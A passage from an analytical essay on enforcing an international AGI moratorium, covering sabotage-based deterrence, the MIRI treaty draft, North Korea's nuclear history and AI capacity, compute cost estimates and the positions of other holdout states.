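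*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, offers a way to restrain the two countries without a treaty. If either country tried to use AI to dominate the other, its rival would sabotage the project. The rival could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, physically attack the data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that the great powers are already close to it.

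Sabotage has some advantages over a moratorium, because neither government has to trust the other, pass a law or agree on when the control problem has been solved. Sabotage could also support Tegmark's claim that each country would stop alone, because a government confident it could disable its rival's AGI project would have less need for its own.

But the threat of sabotage would deter a country from seeking dominance more than from building AGI. Both countries could keep advancing at a similar pace, with neither alarming the other enough to provoke an attack, until one lost control of its AI. Each would also have to guess what the other would tolerate, whereas a treaty can state the limit as a number. A government that relied on sabotage might mistake an ordinary commercial project for a military one and start a war over it.

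A saboteur also has to find the target. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would be as hard for American or Chinese spies to find as for treaty inspectors, and the spies would have no right to visit factories or examine sales records. If algorithms keep improving, both sabotage and inspection will fail because the prohibited training will need few enough chips to hide.

The MIRI draft would let signatories attack a project to build superintelligence as a last resort, but they would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and stop when the project stopped. The Executive Council would then review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate. The treaty would also help deter countries from breaking out of it, because moving chips into a small number of known buildings would make them easier to disable. Relying on sabotage alone would make a later treaty harder to enforce,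 because a government that expected attacks would have good reason to scatter and hide its chips.

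## How would North Korea and other outsiders be brought in?

Scher and colleagues expect that a moratorium that only the United States and China obeyed would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Tegmark says little about how to prevent this. The two powers "push" everybody else to sign in Web Summit's account and strong-arm them in *The Hopium Wars*. His example in Lisbon was North Korea. The United States and China have already spent more than 20 years trying to persuade it to give up nuclear weapons.

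### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had offered to supply it with reactors. It didn't let the IAEA's inspectors start work until 1992, and they soon found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. When the inspectors asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

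Bill Clinton's government considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years, although the new reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the NPT on one day's notice, claiming it had served the rest of the notice period ten years earlier.

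China then hosted the Six-Party Talks, which also included the United States, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In September 2005 North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for aid and security assurances. It stayed away from the talks after a dispute over about $25 million in a Macau bank, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Negotiators later got it to disable parts of Yongbyon, but they couldn't agree on verification, and North Korea quit the talks in 2009.

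The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test and tightened them through 2017, and China and Russia voted for them. The last rounds banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports, and its exports fell by more than 80% in 2018. Kim Jong-un met Trump three times in 2018 and 2019 but kept his weapons.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that had documented violations of the sanctions on North Korea since 2009, and China abstained. The sanctions are still legally in force. *What is TraderTraitor?* (Financial Express, 2026) describes the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, through which the United States and ten other countries now do the panel's work. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Kim Jong-un visited a new enrichment plant in June that is part of a plan to expand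 his nuclear forces "exponentially".

### Why China held back

China had the means to apply much more pressure. About 98% of North Korea's official foreign trade in 2025 was with China, according to KBIA's *Xi gives North Korea's Kim lavish welcome in Beijing, pledges closer ties* (2026). But China feared the collapse of North Korea's government more than its weapons. If the government fell, refugees might cross into China, and a united Korea allied with the United States might bring American troops close to the Chinese border. China therefore supported sanctions that punished North Korea but not ones that might have brought down its government.

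Russia has since made Chinese pressure less effective. North Korea has sent Russia weapons and troops for the war in Ukraine, so Kim Jong-un can seek support from Moscow, which can also veto new sanctions. Xi also has reasons to stay on good terms with Kim. Kwak Gil Sup, who runs a website on North Korean affairs, told KBIA that Xi wants to use Kim as leverage over Trump.

In May 2026 Trump said that he and Xi had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea", according to The Korea Times' *China must commit to NK denuclearization* (2026). On 1 December Xi received Kim Jong-un in Beijing with a 21-gun salute and promised closer economic ties. Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China* notes that the word "denuclearization" was absent from this summit, as it was from the two leaders' meetings in September 2025 and June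 2026. The fourth link is weaker if China won't press its neighbour, even in words, over weapons it says it opposes.

Tegmark could reply that AGI would change China's interests. North Korea's bombs mostly threaten South Korea, Japan and the United States, so China can tolerate them. An AGI that nobody controls would threaten the Chinese Communist Party too, and preventing it might be worth the risk of North Korea collapsing. Pressure could also start earlier. By 2017, sanctions could succeed only if North Korea gave up weapons it already had, whereas an AI embargo would only have to stop it from getting chips it lacks.

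But China's interests would change only if its leaders thought AGI was uncontrollable. If they thought Kim Jong-un could control an AGI, they might treat it like his nuclear weapons. He could also use the threat of AGI to demand aid, as his father used the plutonium programme to get oil. Bluffing would be easier with AGI because an AI project has no equivalent of a nuclear test, which seismographs abroad can detect.

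### What North Korea can do with AI

North Korea's known AI research is small and uses old equipment. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts 161 North Korean publications on AI from 2017 to 2023, against about 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026), in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, describes a South Korean study of more recent North Korean papers. The North Korean researchers had used a gaming card, a smartphone chip and Nvidia's Tesla P100, all released between 2016 and 2018. These were good enough to recognise faces, synthesise speech and track objects in video. The study found no proof of large-scale AI infrastructure.

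An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second and a P100 does about 20 trillion in the same number format, so it would take around 50 P100s to match one H100. Published papers may not show the army's best equipment, but they don't suggest that North Korea is close to training a frontier model. In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, the political scientist Sang-bae Kim thinks it can't build one because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. He worries more about what it can do with modest AI, such as guiding drones and automating cyberattacks.

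In October 2026 North Korea showed its first chatbot, "Fountain of Wisdom", which answers questions about science and technology but doesn't allow political ones. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it isn't clear whether the developers trained their own model or adapted someone else's.

North Korea gets some of its AI expertise abroad. A 2016 UN resolution prohibits scientific cooperation with it, but 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes continuing research ties. According to The Moscow Times (2025), the director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University said it was sending students and researchers to countries including Russia, though he called the sanctions a significant obstacle.

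It also sends workers to foreign companies under false identities. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who interviewed with an AI organisation while a language model wrote his answers. About 20 other companies offering AI jobs expressed interest in him the same day. Most of these workers are there to earn money, but some have permission to steal their employers' technology. The spy agency reportedly has a new AI research unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train such workers.

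This makes theft a more plausible route to AGI for North Korea than training. Copying a finished model's weights would save it most of the chips, electricity and research needed to train its own. If the United States and China built AGI and forbade it to everyone else, they would create the model North Korea was most likely to steal, which is a good argument for a moratorium that binds both of them.

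### What could stolen money buy?

North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. At $30,000 each, that would buy 50,000 H100s. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier calculations, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take

5 × 10²⁶ / (50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds,

or about 290 days. That amount of training is an estimate for a leading model of 2025.

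The price is reasonable, since Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 H100s works out to $31,250 each, though smugglers would presumably charge much more than the list price. The estimate also assumes that engineers keep the chips about 40% busy, which takes experience with large clusters that no North Korean team is known to have. However, using a faster number format and keeping the chips 50% busy would cut the time to less than four months.

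The amount is out of date. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports a theft on 29 October that was four times as large. By late November, authorities and companies had frozen more than $2.7 billion of it, according to CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*. That leaves up to $3.6 billion, before laundering costs. North Korea denies responsibility for such thefts.

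| Assumptions | H100s | Approximate power | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion, $30,000 a chip | 50,000 | 50 megawatts | 290 days |
| The same, with a faster format and 50% useful work | 50,000 | 50 megawatts | 117 days |
| $1.5 billion, $90,000 a chip | 16,700 | 17 megawatts | 2.4 years |
| $3.6 billion, $30,000 a chip | 120,000 | 120 megawatts | 121 days |

The power column is based on one kilowatt per chip, including cooling. By South Korean estimates, North Korea generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so 50 megawatts would be a little under 2% of its average output. The government could free up that much power by cutting off other users, but keeping the supply steady for ten months on an unreliable grid would be harder. Satellites can usually spot a data centre that uses a fifth as much power.

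North Korea would probably find it harder to obtain 50,000 chips than to pay for them. That is only about a quarter of 1% of the world's frontier AI chips, but it is a lot to smuggle into a country where scientists publish work done on a gaming card. The money would also have to cover buildings, networking and spare parts, and the nuclear programme would compete for it. Even so, chips, power and skill probably limit North Korea more than money does.

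The calculation uses a high threshold, however, because a leading model of 2025 took 500 times as much training compute as MIRI's draft would allow. A thousand H100 chips could exceed the draft's limit in a month and would cost $30 million, or 2% of the amount stolen from Bybit.

### Chips, sanctions and threats

The MIRI draft would let only members own or operate AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre, similarly proposes that members keep high-end hardware from non-members and help one another manage their AI systems. Withholding hardware resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, but it should be more powerful, because South Korea could have made its own CFCs, while almost no country can make its own advanced chips.

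For North Korea, the embargo would depend largely on Chinese customs officers. The P100s were already subject to American export controls. According to the South Korean study, such equipment probably arrives through networks centred on China, with shippers and financiers in South-East Asia. China could close many of these routes if it wanted to. It would also have to guard the AI chips it makes itself.

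A customer can also rent chips remotely. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, 50,000 H100s for 290 days would cost about $700 million, less than half the purchase price, and the cloud company would supply the electricity. hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services* describes a 38 North study that recommends stricter checks on cloud customers for this reason. Identity checks alone may not be enough, because North Korean workers have learned to get past them with doctored photographs, deepfakes and altered voices. A cloud company would be more likely to notice a customer renting 50,000 chips for ten months. Small rentals spread over many companies would be harder to notice, but slow connections between the sites would make them less useful for training.

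Under the MIRI draft, if an embargo failed, members would normally try sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, or an appeal to the Security Council, before using force. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues admit, and Russia could veto any that went through the Council. The United States and China could impose their own sanctions, which could be harsher than anything the UN has agreed to because North Korea trades so much with China.

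Using force against North Korea would be extremely dangerous. The precedents in the MIRI draft include the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. Unlike Iraq and Iran at the time of those attacks, North Korea has nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Kim Jong-un has said that he would treat even an attempt to deny its nuclear status as a declaration of war. Sabotage would be less likely to start a war, but the United States reportedly tried a cyberattack on North Korea's nuclear programme, similar to the one on Iran, and failed because the computers were too isolated to reach.

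Inducements might work better on a country that has little to give up. China could offer Kim Jong-un the trade and infrastructure he wants if he let inspectors visit any large data centre. The Agreed Framework suggests that such a deal could hold for years, but that it would need to cover every route to AGI, because North Korea froze its plutonium programme and then pursued uranium. Rewarding one holdout also gives others a reason to hold out, so the benefits would have to be open to every country that signed.

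### Open-weight models

A chip embargo restricts training, but a country can avoid most of that training by downloading an open-weight model. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by months. A sanctioned government can copy them as easily as anyone else, and 38 North says North Korea often prefers reusing open-source work to developing its own.

Running or improving an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one. The MIRI draft allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. At the rate used above, 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in three days, and 16 would reach it in six months. North Korea could therefore take a capable model and train it further for military use, perhaps without a data centre big enough for a satellite to find.

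A published model wouldn't necessarily give an outsider AGI. If it fell far short, closing the gap might still take a frontier-sized training run. But the embargo would have come too late if the model could already do much of the work of AI research. The United States and China would therefore have to restrict the publication of their most capable models by the time they stopped training better ones. Nobody can recall published copies, so each month of delay would let every outsider start from a more capable model.

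A moratorium would at least keep North Korea and other outsiders from getting more capable open models, since the most capable ones come from the United States and China. But China would have to give up its policy of releasing open models, which brings it influence abroad, before it could reasonably ask North Korea for anything.

### Holdouts with more to work with

Other countries are much better placed than North Korea to build AGI. The table gives a rough view of the resources each could use and what might persuade it to stop.

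| Outsider | Main assets | Strongest lever | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Stolen money, hackers | Chinese trade and customs checks | China fears its collapse |
| Russia | Scientists, energy | Chinese supplies | Nuclear weapons and a UN veto |
| Gulf states | Money, energy, new data centres | American chip licences and military protection | They can attract foreign developers |
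| India | Engineers, a large market | Chips and a share in decisions | It has long rejected unequal treaties |
| Israel | Researchers, chip designers | American military support | Washington may look away |
| Relocated companies | Skilled staff, capital | Laws at home and access to chips | Weak or corrupt hosts |

Russia would be the hardest to coerce. It is already under heavy Western sanctions and could veto any UN sanctions. It depends on China for much of its imported technology, so Beijing would again have to apply most of the pressure. But China needs Russia far more than it needs North Korea. Russia could also sell protection to other holdouts, as it now does to Kim Jong-un. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November but agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

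The Gulf states could obtain much more computing power. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. At a kilowatt per chip, it could power a million H100s, 20 times as many as in the North Korean example, and complete the same training run in about two weeks. But the chips require American licences, and the Gulf monarchies rely on the United States for defence. Washington could probably make them sign if it was willing to offend wealthy customers.

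India is harder to threaten. The Indian government said in 2025 that its AI programme offered researchers and companies about 38,000 chips, which is not far below the 50,000 in the example, though not all are as powerful as an H100. An AGI moratorium would avoid the inequality that India objects to in the NPT, but India would probably want a say in running it.

Israel would be a test of whether the United States could be as strict with a friend as Coe and Vaynman's theory requires. If Washington settled for keeping an Israeli AGI project quiet, as it did with Israel's nuclear weapons, China would have an excuse to protect a project in Pakistan or Russia.

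Companies could leave too, which is the danger Tegmark emphasises in the essay. A laboratory could register in a country with a weak government, employ people elsewhere and rent chips in a third country. The MIRI draft would make every member responsible for the part of the project on its own territory, so the company would need all three governments to ignore it. The host country couldn't supply the chips by itself, and the United States and China could prosecute citizens who worked for the company. This is the easiest case, since few small governments would accept serious sanctions to protect a foreign company.

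Trump has already threatened to penalise American companies that try to build data centres abroad, though not for safety reasons. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he announced the penalties in November, arguing that companies should build in the United States. If he enforced them, Gulf states would have less computing power with which to resist a moratorium, but they might also turn to Chinese suppliers. The United States and China would have to agree on a common chip export policy before either could threaten to withhold chips.

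### Would two countries be dictating to the rest?

Most countries can't build AGI and lose nothing by promising not to, but they could lose a lot from a treaty that controlled their access to ordinary AI. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. For a country such as Kenya or Vietnam, reliable access to medical and educational AI could be worth more than a right to build something it can't afford. The offer would also give governments a reason to report a secret project, since they would lose those benefits if the treaty collapsed.

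The safest way to share AI is to let members use it over the internet from monitored data centres, because a country that never receives the chips can't train with them. But the countries hosting those data centres could switch the service off during an unrelated dispute. Members would have more secure access with chips on their own soil, but inspectors would have more sites to watch.

The MIRI draft gives the rest of the world very little power. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, and could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves. Other member countries could recommend changes, but the council could ignore them. A French or Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, which would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. Other member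 countries would have no right to that information. In return, the council's members would fund the regular budget.

Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and more realistic, since no agreement could work without the United States and China. They would allow it to expand, and they expect militarily and economically powerful states to join only if the terms suit their interests. That fairly describes how great powers behave, but it won't persuade a government asked to open its laboratories to two foreign intelligence services. A government that felt coerced might sign and then enforce the rules halfheartedly, which would make it easier for a company to evade them there.

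The two powers could not strong-arm outsiders alone. A chip embargo would also need the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which could demand seats in the negotiations or concessions in return. Aguirre's plan addresses this by including every country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing in the first negotiations. Such a deal would take longer to agree than one between two presidents, but the countries enforcing the embargo would have helped write it.
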